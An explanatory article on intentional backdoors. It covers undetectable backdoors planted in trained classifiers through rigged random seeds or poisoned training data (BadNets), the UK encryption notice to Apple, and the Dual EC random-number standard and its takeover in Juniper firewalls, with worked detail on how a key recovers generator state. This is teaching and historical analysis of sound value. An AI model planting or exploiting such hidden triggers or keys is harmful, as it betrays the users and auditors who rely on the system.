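# Intentional backdoors in machine learning models and technical standards: how they are planted, hidden and found

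## What a planted weakness is, and how a trained model differs from a written standard

A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately builds into a system. It gives anyone who knows a secret, called the backdoor key, a power over the system that other people lack. The key may be a long number or a password. In some machine learning models, it is knowledge of the trigger, the input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. Cryptographers have found backdoors in published standards, the documents that specify how manufacturers should encrypt phone calls or generate random numbers. Machine learning researchers have shown, mostly by building their own examples, that trained models can also contain backdoors.

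An intelligence agency that wants a backdoor usually wants one that only it can use. Agencies call this NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The backdoor stays exclusive only while nobody else knows the key, so the agency can lose that exclusivity without noticing.

### What counts as a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan. The bank tests it on applications Snoogle never saw and is satisfied because it makes few errors. But Snoogle has built in a mechanism by which a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells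 customers what to change.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor formally. An honest training procedure, Train, takes the data and returns a classifier h, which maps each application x to +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a key, bk. Activate then takes any x and the key and produces a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The definition also requires that no feasible computation can tell h̃ from h. A model can have a backdoor without meeting this last requirement, which concerns concealment, and many real backdoors would fail it.

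Suppose instead that Snoogle is honest but careless, and its training data contained so few tiny loans that the classifier approves every request under £100. This is a bug rather than a planted weakness, because nobody intended it and there is no key, so any customer who stumbles on it can profit. The same flaw could be a bug or a planted weakness, depending on what its maker knew. A competent saboteur will therefore choose a weakness that looks like a bug, so that if it is discovered, they need only apologise and patch it.

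Or suppose a patient customer tries thousands of small alterations to an application until one of them turns a refusal into an approval. The customer has found an adversarial example, an input chosen to make a model err. Honestly trained classifiers commonly have them. Snoogle's doctored applications are adversarial examples too, in the literal sense, so the distinction needs some care, and Goldwasser and colleagues give four grounds for it:

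- A trainer could plant a backdoor even if the official training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples at all.
- Anyone may hunt for a natural adversarial example, whereas the planted sort requires the key.
- Proof that the trainer ran the agreed method on the agreed data does not exclude a backdoor, because the trainer may have rigged the random numbers that the method uses.
- The planted sort can need a far smaller change. For an input made of d numbers they put it at about d^ε, for some small ε, against about √d for natural examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 2.5 against 100.

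The last ground is the least reliable in practice, and the key is a better basis for the distinction. The √d comes from a geometric argument that puts a likely upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but real classifiers often fail on much smaller changes.

In a third variation, Snoogle's contract gives it the right to override the classifier when fraud investigators ask, and the bank and its customers know this. This is a declared access feature. It may be unwise, since a thief could steal the override password as easily as a backdoor key, and its code might be identical to a backdoor's. But because they know about the override, customers can take their business elsewhere and an auditor can demand a log of every use.

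### Training, weights and seeds

Snoogle could hide a weakness in the trained model it delivers. A very small loan classifier might multiply the applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by 0.8, multiply the requested amount by −0.5, add the two and approve the loan if the total is above zero. Someone who earns £30,000 and asks for £40,000 scores 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 and gets the loan. The 0.8 and the −0.5 are weights, and no programmer has to choose them. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs the classifier on past cases with known answers, and after errors shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. A neural network chains many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, and a large language model has billions of weights.

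The arbitrary starting values are normally random because training otherwise tends to get stuck in poor configurations, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator that stretches one short number, the seed, into a long stream with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same stream, so a trainer who publishes the seed along with the code and the data lets other people repeat the run, at least approximately. A trainer who keeps the seed private, or swaps the generator for a doctored one, can cheat before training begins. Quanta Magazine compares this tampering to loading a die, whose rolls are still random. Enough rolls expose the bias of an ordinary loaded die, but mathematicians can also construct distributions whose bias is extremely hard to detect.

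### Querying a model and reading its weights

A client can examine a finished model by querying it, which means supplying inputs and noting the outputs, or by reading its weights. Which method is practical depends partly on why the client outsourced the training. A company with no machine learning staff hands over its data and tries out the model it receives, while a company that knows exactly which network and training method it wants, and lacks only the computers, can inspect the model closely.

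Querying a classifier gives good information about its average behaviour but almost none about rare inputs. If it errs on 3 per cent of the bank's held-back applications, it will probably err on about 3 per cent of similar ones in future. But suppose the trigger is a particular pattern of 40 bits scattered through the customer's profile. A random profile matches it about once in 1.1 trillion tries, so even a million random tests have only roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it.

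Reading the weights can expose a mechanism that no test triggered. In the simplest design that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer adds a separate routine that checks for a secret pattern and controls the output when the pattern appears. Michael Kim, one of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that this routine might be plain Python code. An engineer who opened the package could well spot it, but she still could not work out how to trigger it. With the file, she can also record a digital fingerprint to detect any later substitution, and trace which parts of the network respond to a given input.

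She cannot tell how the model behaves by reading its file. The file is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and in general the only way to learn what a large network does with an input is to run it. The file also doesn't prove that the supplier is using it. If the bank reaches the classifier over the internet, it can only learn what the live service does by sending queries, and the results will include the effect of any filter or switch that Snoogle has put around the model.

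Researchers grade how well a backdoor is hidden by the inspector's access to the model, not the attacker's. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible computation reveals it to someone who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if the same holds even for someone who can see all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that both kinds exist, though the white-box proof covers only some simple networks.

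The first well-known demonstration of a backdoored network was much cruder. In the 2017 paper *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign classifier on data they had poisoned by adding mislabeled images of stop signs bearing a small sticker. The network classified ordinary signs well but mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. The sticker alone triggered the error, so anyone who learned of it could use the backdoor.

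### How the request reaches the designer

Snoogle acts for its own profit, but a government that wants a weakness in someone else's product has to get the request to the designer. Its experts can write the standard or sit on the committee that does. It can pay a company to adopt a weak option, or make that option a condition of a public purchase. It can also regulate, for instance by capping the strength of encryption that firms may export, or serve a secret legal order.

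Britain has taken the last route with Apple. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which obliges the company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. A notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied itself, and can bind firms abroad. Section 255 requires the minister to consult the company first and to weigh the cost, technical feasibility and likely number of users. The company must then comply, and neither it nor its staff may disclose that the notice exists without the minister's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it.

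The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple keeps its own keys to each customer's stored data. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* points out that this lets Apple help customers who lose their phones recover their data, and also lets it decrypt customers' data in response to a lawful request. With the setting on, Apple has no keys to most of that data and cannot hand it over in readable form.

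On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January, demanding a blanket ability to view encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) recounts the episode. In that judgment, the judges refused the government's request to keep even the parties' names secret. By then Apple had stopped offering new British users the setting for end-to-end encryption of some data. Apple's support page lists ten categories of data that lose this option in Britain, including device backups, photos and notes. On the same page, Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will.

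The government dropped the first notice after months of negotiation with the Trump administration and issued a second that covers only British customers, according to the Reuters report *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* in The Jerusalem Post. Apple challenged that too. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice and rejected the argument that saying so would harm national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as quoted in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

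The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal has not yet considered whether it is lawful, and Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other grounds, that the power does not extend to regulating the security a company offers its customers. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, new British users still could not turn the setting on. Those who already had it would eventually have to switch it off themselves, since Apple cannot do it for them, but Apple had set no deadline.

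Whether any of this amounts to a backdoor depends on how a company complies. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used for years to help the police, and compared it to a judge's authority to search a house. Default iCloud storage fits the description of declared access, because Apple tells its customers that it holds the keys. Apple also withdrew the stronger setting openly. It would have created a backdoor in the strict sense if it had complied by keeping the setting available while secretly holding a copy of the keys. The public record does not show that the government asked for this, but the ban on disclosure makes it possible, because a company that had complied in that way could not lawfully say so. Outsiders also cannot tell how many other companies have received notices, and nobody had publicly appealed against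 one before Apple did.

### A page of constants and a file of weights

Standards and trained models differ in where a designer can put a weakness. A standard is a fixed, written description of an algorithm that anyone with a copy can read and implement. Its constants are few enough to print, so a sceptical reader can ask where each one came from. Careful designers answer in advance by deriving the constants from a public rule, such as the digits of pi, that leaves little room for a hidden choice. Everyone who follows the standard uses the same constants, so a flaw found in one copy is present in all of them. These properties don't make a standard safe. Dual EC, a random-number standard that anyone could download, contained constants that could conceal a secret key, although readers could at least see those constants and be suspicious of them.

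Unlike a written standard, a trained model has no obvious place to start looking for a planted weakness. It has billions of weights, and even an honest developer can't usefully explain why one of them is 0.0137, because the value came from training and nobody wrote down what it does. New versions come out every few months. A company that runs its model as an online service can change it overnight or give different customers different models, so a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

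Some of the differences between models and standards favour those defending a model. A backdoor in a standard can remain in installed equipment for decades, while one in a model has to survive each round of retraining or be planted again. A defender who has the model's weights can also alter them or train them further within hours, whereas changing a standard requires a committee to act and then years of replacing hardware.

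How these advantages balance out depends on the case, and four questions help to settle it.

In the bank example, Snoogle and its paying customers can use the weakness. Perhaps anyone who compares a few cleaned applications with the originals and works out the pattern can use it too. A backdoor is non-replicable if outsiders cannot use it on new inputs, even after seeing it used.

The bank's chances of finding the backdoor depend on whether it can only query the classifier or can also read the weights, and on how well Snoogle has hidden the mechanism.

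Intent is hard to prove. Even if the bank catches the classifier approving an absurd loan, Snoogle can call it a training error, because classifiers do make such errors. A receipt showing that a customer paid for profile-cleaning would be better evidence than anything in the model's weights.

Who can remove it? The bank can always discard the classifier and train its own, which is the job it hired Snoogle to do.

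## Dual EC: a published random-number standard with a secret key

Dual EC is a method of generating random-looking numbers for encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in June 2006 as one of four approved generators and removed it in June 2015. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, designed it. The standard specified two constants, and whoever chose them could have done so in a way that let them predict the generator's output.

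Encryption keys are random numbers, and a key protects a message only as long as nobody can guess it. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses that to seed a generator, which computes a longer stream of random-looking numbers. An eavesdropper can see some of them. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, for example, each side sends the other some unencrypted random numbers so that no two connections are alike. Each side then draws secret numbers from its own generator, and the two use them to agree on a key. An eavesdropper must therefore be unable to learn anything about the secret numbers from the public ones.

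### How the backdoor key works

A generator of this sort keeps a hidden number called its state. In each round, it uses the state to compute an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, so it must be infeasible to work out the state from an output.

Dual EC does both computations on an elliptic curve, which here means a finite set of points (x, y) whose coordinates satisfy a fixed equation modulo a large prime. A rule for adding points lets a computer multiply a point by a whole number, so that 3P is P + P + P. With shortcuts it can find sP almost instantly, even if s is 77 digits long. Nobody knows a feasible way to go back from P and sP to s, which cryptographers call the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. NIST's document specified several curves, of which the most used was P-256, and two points on each, P and Q. If s is the state and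 x( ) means "take the x-coordinate", then:

- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

These look like two separate one-way calculations, and for most people they are. But suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can turn an output straight into the next state, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain:

1. Take the output, x(sQ), and solve the curve's equation for the missing y-coordinate. This gives the point R = sQ. (There are two solutions, y and −y, but both lead to the same answer in the end.)
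2. Multiply R by d. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of the result. This is x(sP), the next state.

The number d is the backdoor key. Its holder never learns s and never solves the hard problem.

This analogue of Dual EC uses remainders in place of curve points so that it can be checked by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept, and "multiply the point by s" becomes "raise to the power s". The number h = 5 stands for Q, and the secret key is d = 6. P is represented by g = 5⁶, which leaves 8. If the state is 3, the generator outputs 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and its next state is 8³ = 512, which leaves 6. An eavesdropper sees only the 10, but one who holds the key can compute 10⁶, which also leaves 6, the new state. The key holder can then predict the next output,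 5⁶, which leaves 8.

Without the key, the eavesdropper would have to find which power of 5 gives 8. There are only 22 exponents to try modulo 23, but about 10⁷⁷ on P-256. Even the best known shortcuts for P-256 need around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can perform.

On P-256, the real algorithm discards the 16 most significant bits of the x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 (30 bytes). The key holder therefore has to try at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing bits. About half of these don't correspond to any point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. For each one, the key holder computes the next state and the output it would produce, then compares that output with the generator's next bytes. A computer can do this in seconds. If the designers had discarded 128 bits instead of 16, the search would have taken up to 2¹²⁸ guesses and the key would have been useless.

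Some d with P = dQ exists for any two such points on the curve, including points chosen innocently. There is a backdoor only if someone knows d. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q, but a designer can pick d first and derive one point from the other.

This makes Dual EC a good candidate for an exclusive backdoor. The backdoor stays exclusive only if its holder keeps d secret, the discrete logarithm problem remains hard, and nobody replaces the points. Anyone who can change Q inside a product can install their own key, as intruders apparently did in Juniper's firewalls, according to ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015).

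### How to choose a point without learning the key

Long before 2006, cryptographers guarded against this by deriving constants from a public rule. They call these verifiable constants, or nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. For Dual EC, the designer would publish some arbitrary text, run it through a hash function (a public procedure that scrambles any text into a number of fixed length), and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve had that x-coordinate, the designer would try the next text in a fixed order. Anyone could repeat the procedure and check that it gave the same Q.

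The designer would then have a point but no key, because the hash produces the point without using d. In the analogue, one could keep g = 8 and take h from the first six digits of pi. Dividing 314,159 by 23 leaves 2, so h = 2. A key still exists, namely 3, because 2³ = 8. Anyone can find it with numbers this small, but at full size nobody could, including the designer.

Hashing a text to get Q would not rule out a backdoor if the designer could also choose P, because they could then pick a secret d and publish P = dQ. But Dual EC took as its P the standard base point of P-256, which NIST already used elsewhere, so a hashed Q would have been enough. Verifiable constants are less reassuring when a designer can pick among many plausible rules for generating them, but that freedom would have helped little here, since each new Q would have come with a new unknown d.

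John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, later said in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that whoever chooses P and Q can do it in a way that lets them know a backdoor, or in a way that lets them prove they don't.

### How Dual EC got into three standards

A committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that writes standards for banks began work on random-number generation around 1998. Kelsey recalled in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that it made little progress until about 2003, by which time most of the people doing the work came from NIST and the NSA. ANSI's drafts were not public and its finished standards cost money, so few academics saw them. NIST later published essentially the same text for free as Special Publication 800-90.

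Meanwhile, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was finishing its own standard, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the 2003 draft, 19 approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later printed. The standard ISO published in 2005 included Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover" and suspect that the phrase "a challenge in finesse" in an NSA memo refers to it.

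The NSA kept its name off the design. Several NSA employees took part in a NIST workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson, of the company Entrust, presented Dual EC. Johnson conceded that it was slow but argued that it offered "increased assurance" because its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. NIST's document listed two authors, both from NIST. One of them, Kelsey, lacked the expertise to assess this part. In an internal draft, after a paragraph repeating the argument about assurance, he wrote in brackets that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked someone who understood the attacks to check it.

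On 27 October 2004 Kelsey sent Johnson an email with the subject line "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", asking where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour. He wrote that P was the curve's usual base point and that "Q is (in essence) the public key for some random private key." He added that one could also have generated Q the same way as a standard base point, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

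A private key here is a number that someone multiplies P by to get Q. Anyone who has it can compute d with one easy division, so Johnson had just told NIST that the backdoor key had existed at some point. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, had worked out how to exploit the backdoor in Dual EC by January 2005, when Certicom applied for a patent on the technique. The application covered ways to use the backdoor, for instance to give police access, and ways to prevent it, including deriving Q from a hash. Brown and Vanstone also noted that web connections expose the random numbers the key holder needs. The patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005. Nobody imposed secrecy, and the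 full application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard. It attracted almost no attention until December 2013.

Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also raised the problem with the ANSI committee in 2005. By Kelsey's account, the NSA replied that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for certification, but did not mind if other users generated their own. Kelsey said in a 2013 talk that the danger "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. The obvious remedy was to generate new, verifiable points and make them the default, but the committee kept the NSA's points and added an optional procedure for generating others.

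The option to choose other points was close to useless. NIST advised against alternative points, in case they turned out to be weak, and required any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the government's standard for encryption modules, to use the supplied ones. That rule was already in the June 2004 draft, and the committee left it unchanged when it added the option. Many vendors implemented NIST's generators to get certified, so they had no reason to choose their own points. The cryptographer Matthew Green adds on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that the detailed procedure appeared only in the ANSI document, which users had to buy. Neither he nor Kelsey knew of anyone who had used it.

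NIST also had a reason unrelated to backdoors to change the design. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and in May two researchers in Eindhoven, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, strengthened the result. The obvious fix was to discard many more bits per round, which would also have kept the holder of the secret key from predicting the output. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

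### The revision of March 2007

NIST let users mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the generator's state at each request. In the 2006 version this often broke the backdoor, apparently by accident. The key holder could still turn an output x(sQ) into x(sP), but x(sP) was no longer the next state, because the generator mixed the extra input into s before multiplying P by the result. There is no known way to compute the new product from sP, even for someone who knows the extra input. The backdoor still worked if a single request produced more than 30 bytes, because the generator mixed in no extra input between blocks.

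In March 2007 NIST issued a revision that added a step at the end of each request, in which the generator replaces s with x(sP). The generator then mixes in extra input at the start of the next request. The key holder knows x(sP), so they now only have to guess the extra input, which is often easy.

The revision's official purpose was to limit the damage if somebody stole the state. In the 2006 version, a thief who obtained s just after a request could recompute the number the generator had just output, which was a small but real flaw. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the natural fix was to mix in fresh input right after each output and then update the state, which is simpler and more efficient. That makes the revision suspicious, but a committee could also have arrived at it honestly, and nothing published shows who proposed it or why.

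### Discovery and seven years of delay

Shumow and Ferguson made the attack public in August 2007, in a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. The slides, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, include a test. The two researchers chose a random d of their own, replaced Q with dP, and tried to recover the generator's state from its output. In every run 32 bytes were enough to identify it uniquely. (That is slightly lucky. Two bytes beyond a full block should quite often leave a false candidate among the 32,768, so a careful attacker would want a few more.)

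They said on a slide headed "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING" that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. They did not know how Q had been chosen, so they could not tell whether the designer had the key. They proposed discarding about half the bits of each output, or generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator.

Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, brought the finding to a wider audience that November and advised people not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, was puzzled because, as a trapdoor, it was public and "rather obvious", and the generator was so slow that nobody would use it willingly. He wrote that the key might be held by the NSA, one of its employees acting alone, someone at NIST or on the ANSI committee, or nobody at all, and that no one could prove which.

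NIST replied to Schneier that it was keeping the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This was a poor reason, because a designer who generates d in private and keeps quiet leaves no evidence. Johnson had also told NIST three years earlier that a private key for Q existed. NIST could easily have removed the doubt by publishing a new, hashed Q and recommending it.

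Dual EC remained in commercial products after that, although most cryptographers regarded it as dead. On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They described the SIGINT Enabling Project, a $250 million-a-year programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. When cryptographers then checked NIST's list of certified products, they found Dual EC in dozens of them.

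Dual EC was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE, a widely used toolkit that other firms built into their own software. RSA had adopted Dual EC in 2004, before NIST approved it. In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported, citing two sources familiar with the contract, that the NSA paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC BSAFE's preferred generator. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Former employees said that business managers rather than technical staff handled the deal, and several thought that officials had misled the company. A longer version carried by Reuters (2013) adds that the NSA then cited early use of Dual EC inside the government as an argument for NIST to approve it.

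RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, and denied ever intending to weaken its products. This is narrower than denying that the NSA paid it. RSA said that the NSA had a trusted role in 2004, and that after 2007 the company relied on NIST's judgement. A commentary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, accepts that RSA probably didn't know of the flaw when it signed. But it points out that relying on NIST would explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option after 2007, not why it kept it as the default, since NIST had never recommended any of its four generators over the others.

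In September 2013, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, it issued a draft revision without the algorithm on 21 April 2014 and the final revision on 24 June 2015. The final revision came almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### Attacks on real software

It was still unclear whether the backdoor described in a slide presentation would work against real connections. These reveal only short pieces of the random stream, in an order that depends on the program, and sometimes with other data mixed in. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (April 2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested four software libraries that offered Dual EC and implemented TLS, the protocol that protects web pages.

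The researchers replaced the official points in each library with points they had generated using a known key, because they did not have the NSA's d, if there is one. For three of the four libraries, they had to reverse-engineer compiled programs to find the constants. They then recorded connections, recovered the generator's state and decrypted the traffic. The worst-case times below are for a cluster of 16 processors.

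| Library and situation | What the attacker must guess | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 16 bits, and where a block starts | 0.04 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 63.96 |
| Microsoft SChannel, earlier connections also recorded | 32 bits | 62.97 |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection only | about 34 bits | 182.64 |
| OpenSSL after repair, extra input known | 16 bits | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL after repair, exact time unknown | 16 bits, and up to a million clock readings | 83.32 |

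The attack is faster against RSA's C library than its Java library because the C version exposes more of the generator's output. A server using the C version generates a 32-byte session number and then a 28-byte random value, and sends both unencrypted. Those 60 consecutive bytes always contain a complete 30-byte block and at least one byte of the next, which the attacker can use to check guesses. The attack on the C version takes about two and a half seconds. The Java version exposes only 28 useful bytes, so the attacker has to guess 16 more bits, which takes up to 64 minutes. An attacker who can afford more processors can shorten that time.

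The version of OpenSSL that the laboratory had certified had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual EC switched on, so probably nobody had ever used it that way. The researchers fixed the bug to test the rest. Of the four libraries, only OpenSSL mixed in extra input, which could make attacks require much more computation if the attacker had to guess several unknown values as well as the clock.

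Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack would in most cases cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. The attacker only needs to eavesdrop on the connection, and can break a recording of it years later. With some kinds of signature, breaking one connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote, at the Defense Department's request, a draft extension to TLS called Extended Random, which would have had each side send more random data unencrypted. The stated reason was that 224 bits of public randomness were too few, but Bernstein and colleagues find no technical basis for this. With Dual EC, the extension would have cut the work of an attack like the one on BSAFE for Java by a factor of about 65,000. RSA had included code for the extension in that library but had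 switched it off in the version the researchers examined. The researchers had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it switched on.

These tests prove that a key holder could have read real traffic with little computation. They don't show whether the NSA had the key or ever used it, and they give little indication of how much traffic was exposed. A scan of 8 million servers found only 386 with the mark that identifies the Java library, but the C version leaves no such mark, and the scan would have missed printers, internal networks and other equipment. None of the attacks needed the March 2007 revision. SChannel's programmers had in effect implemented the 2006 version by mistake, but SChannel was still exploitable because it used no extra input.

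### The NSA's account and the argument over intent

Richard George was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, from 2003 to 2011. In a talk in May 2014, he said the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard so that the agency could keep using it. He had told NIST that nobody else would use it, because it was ugly and slow, and that others could choose their own parameters. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover anything in practice, and that nobody had, although Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before.

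George also explained where the points came from, though the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (2024) gives this part only at second hand. He reportedly said that the NSA constantly generates random numbers for purposes as serious as nuclear command, and that staff took what they needed for P and Q from that supply. Choosing numbers randomly does not rule out a backdoor. Johnson's email described Q as the public key of a random private key. If that private key came from the NSA's supply, the agency chose it fairly and still had the key to the backdoor. Green makes the same objection on the podcast, where he says that standard procedures for making a public key also produce the secret one.

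Justin Schuh, a security engineer who once worked at the NSA, argues on the same podcast that a deliberate backdoor in Dual EC makes no sense to anyone who knows the agency. He says the NSA would rather leave a capability unused than see it exposed, yet here it would have put a clumsy backdoor in a public document and sent its own defensive staff to promote it under their own names. Most of the victims would have been American government users. He thinks the standard came out of bureaucracy and the NSA's effort to get its old equipment certified. He is also reluctant to rely on the leaked documents because he cannot check their origin or context.

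Schuh's points count against a carefully planned operation by the defensive branch. They do less to explain why Johnson was told not to discuss other ways of generating Q, or why RSA was paid, since old equipment required neither. Thomas Ptacek, one of the hosts, suggests that the defensive branch may have built a generator with a recovery key for its own legitimate purposes, and that the intelligence branch may then have noticed what it could do if everyone else used it. This explanation fits more of the facts. Green doubts that George was lying and thinks nobody had told him. On the public evidence, a deliberate backdoor is the most likely explanation, but the case depends on emails, leaks and a reported contract.

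In 2015 the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote to the American Mathematical Society's *Notices* that the agency should have dropped Dual EC as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". Green noted that this regret covers only what the NSA did after 2007. The agency's engineers had discussed the problem with the ANSI committee in 2005.

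NIST was more critical of itself. Kelsey said in 2015 that its staff had identified both the bias and the possible backdoor while writing the standard, but had failed to deal properly with either. They lacked expertise in elliptic curves and had relied on the NSA for it. NIST promised to name NSA co-authors in future, answer public comments in public and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought the new procedures mostly would not be enough to stop another such attack unless the agency's culture also changed.

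Anyone with the right training could have spotted the danger in Dual EC by reading the standard, and several people did so independently. The standard didn't explain how Q was chosen, which was reason enough to reject it. But reading it could not establish that the NSA held the key, d. If someone published d, any reader could check it by multiplying Q by d and seeing whether the result was P. The NSA cannot prove that it doesn't have d, because P and Q would look the same whether it kept d, destroyed it or never had it.

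## Juniper: outsiders take over a backdoor in a firewall

In 2008 Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, began using Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls. In 2012 intruders got into the company's source code and replaced Q, one of the algorithm's two constants, with a point of their own. Anyone with the matching key could then read encrypted traffic that passed through the firewalls. Juniper disclosed the change in December 2015.

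A NetScreen device filters traffic at the edge of an office network and runs virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect the office to other offices or to staff elsewhere. Customers included major banks, nine of the top ten telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021).

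### A second generator that never ran

Juniper added Dual EC to version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, in October 2008. It kept the standard P but replaced the NSA's Q with its own. It also meant to hide Dual EC's output by using it only to seed X9.31, an older approved generator built on a cipher. Someone who sees only X9.31's output cannot work out Dual EC's, so the key to Q would have been useless to them.

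Juniper described this design to its customers in October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, as a reason not to worry. But the design did not work. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, took apart dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that X9.31 never ran in the default configuration, because of a misplaced counter:

1. A program asks for random bytes. The main routine sets the counter to 0 and calls another routine to reseed X9.31.
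2. The reseeding routine puts 32 bytes from Dual EC into a shared area of memory. It copies 8 of them as X9.31's seed and 24 as its cipher key, and leaves the counter at 32.
3. The main routine reaches a loop that should overwrite the shared memory with X9.31's output, 8 bytes at a time, until the counter passes 31. The counter already stands at 32, so the loop does nothing.
4. The program collects whatever is in the shared memory, which is 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output.

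In version 6.1, the counter had been local to the main routine, so no other routine could alter it. The mistake is hard to see. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this routine missed it until a fellow researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out on Twitter.

The same release made the raw output much more useful to an eavesdropper. The two sides of a new VPN connection exchange unencrypted random numbers, called nonces. Version 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, which would have been too short, because recovering Dual EC's state takes at least 26 bytes of a single output. Version 6.2 sent 32-byte nonces, enough for a full 30-byte output and two bytes of the next. ScreenOS also began to reseed at every call instead of once every 10,000 calls, so all its random numbers now came straight from Dual EC.

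One more change, in version 6.2, let an eavesdropper with the key break a connection using only that connection's traffic. A key holder can run the generator forwards from a nonce but not backwards, so the firewall must have generated the nonce before the secret number it uses to agree on an encryption key. Version 6.2 prepared nonces in advance and filled the queue of nonces before the queue of secret numbers, although someone reading the main connection code would conclude that the secret number came first. On a firewall with one VPN configuration, outputs 1 to 4 became nonces and outputs 5 and 6 became secret numbers. The first connection used outputs 1 and 5, and the key holder could compute output 5 from output 1.

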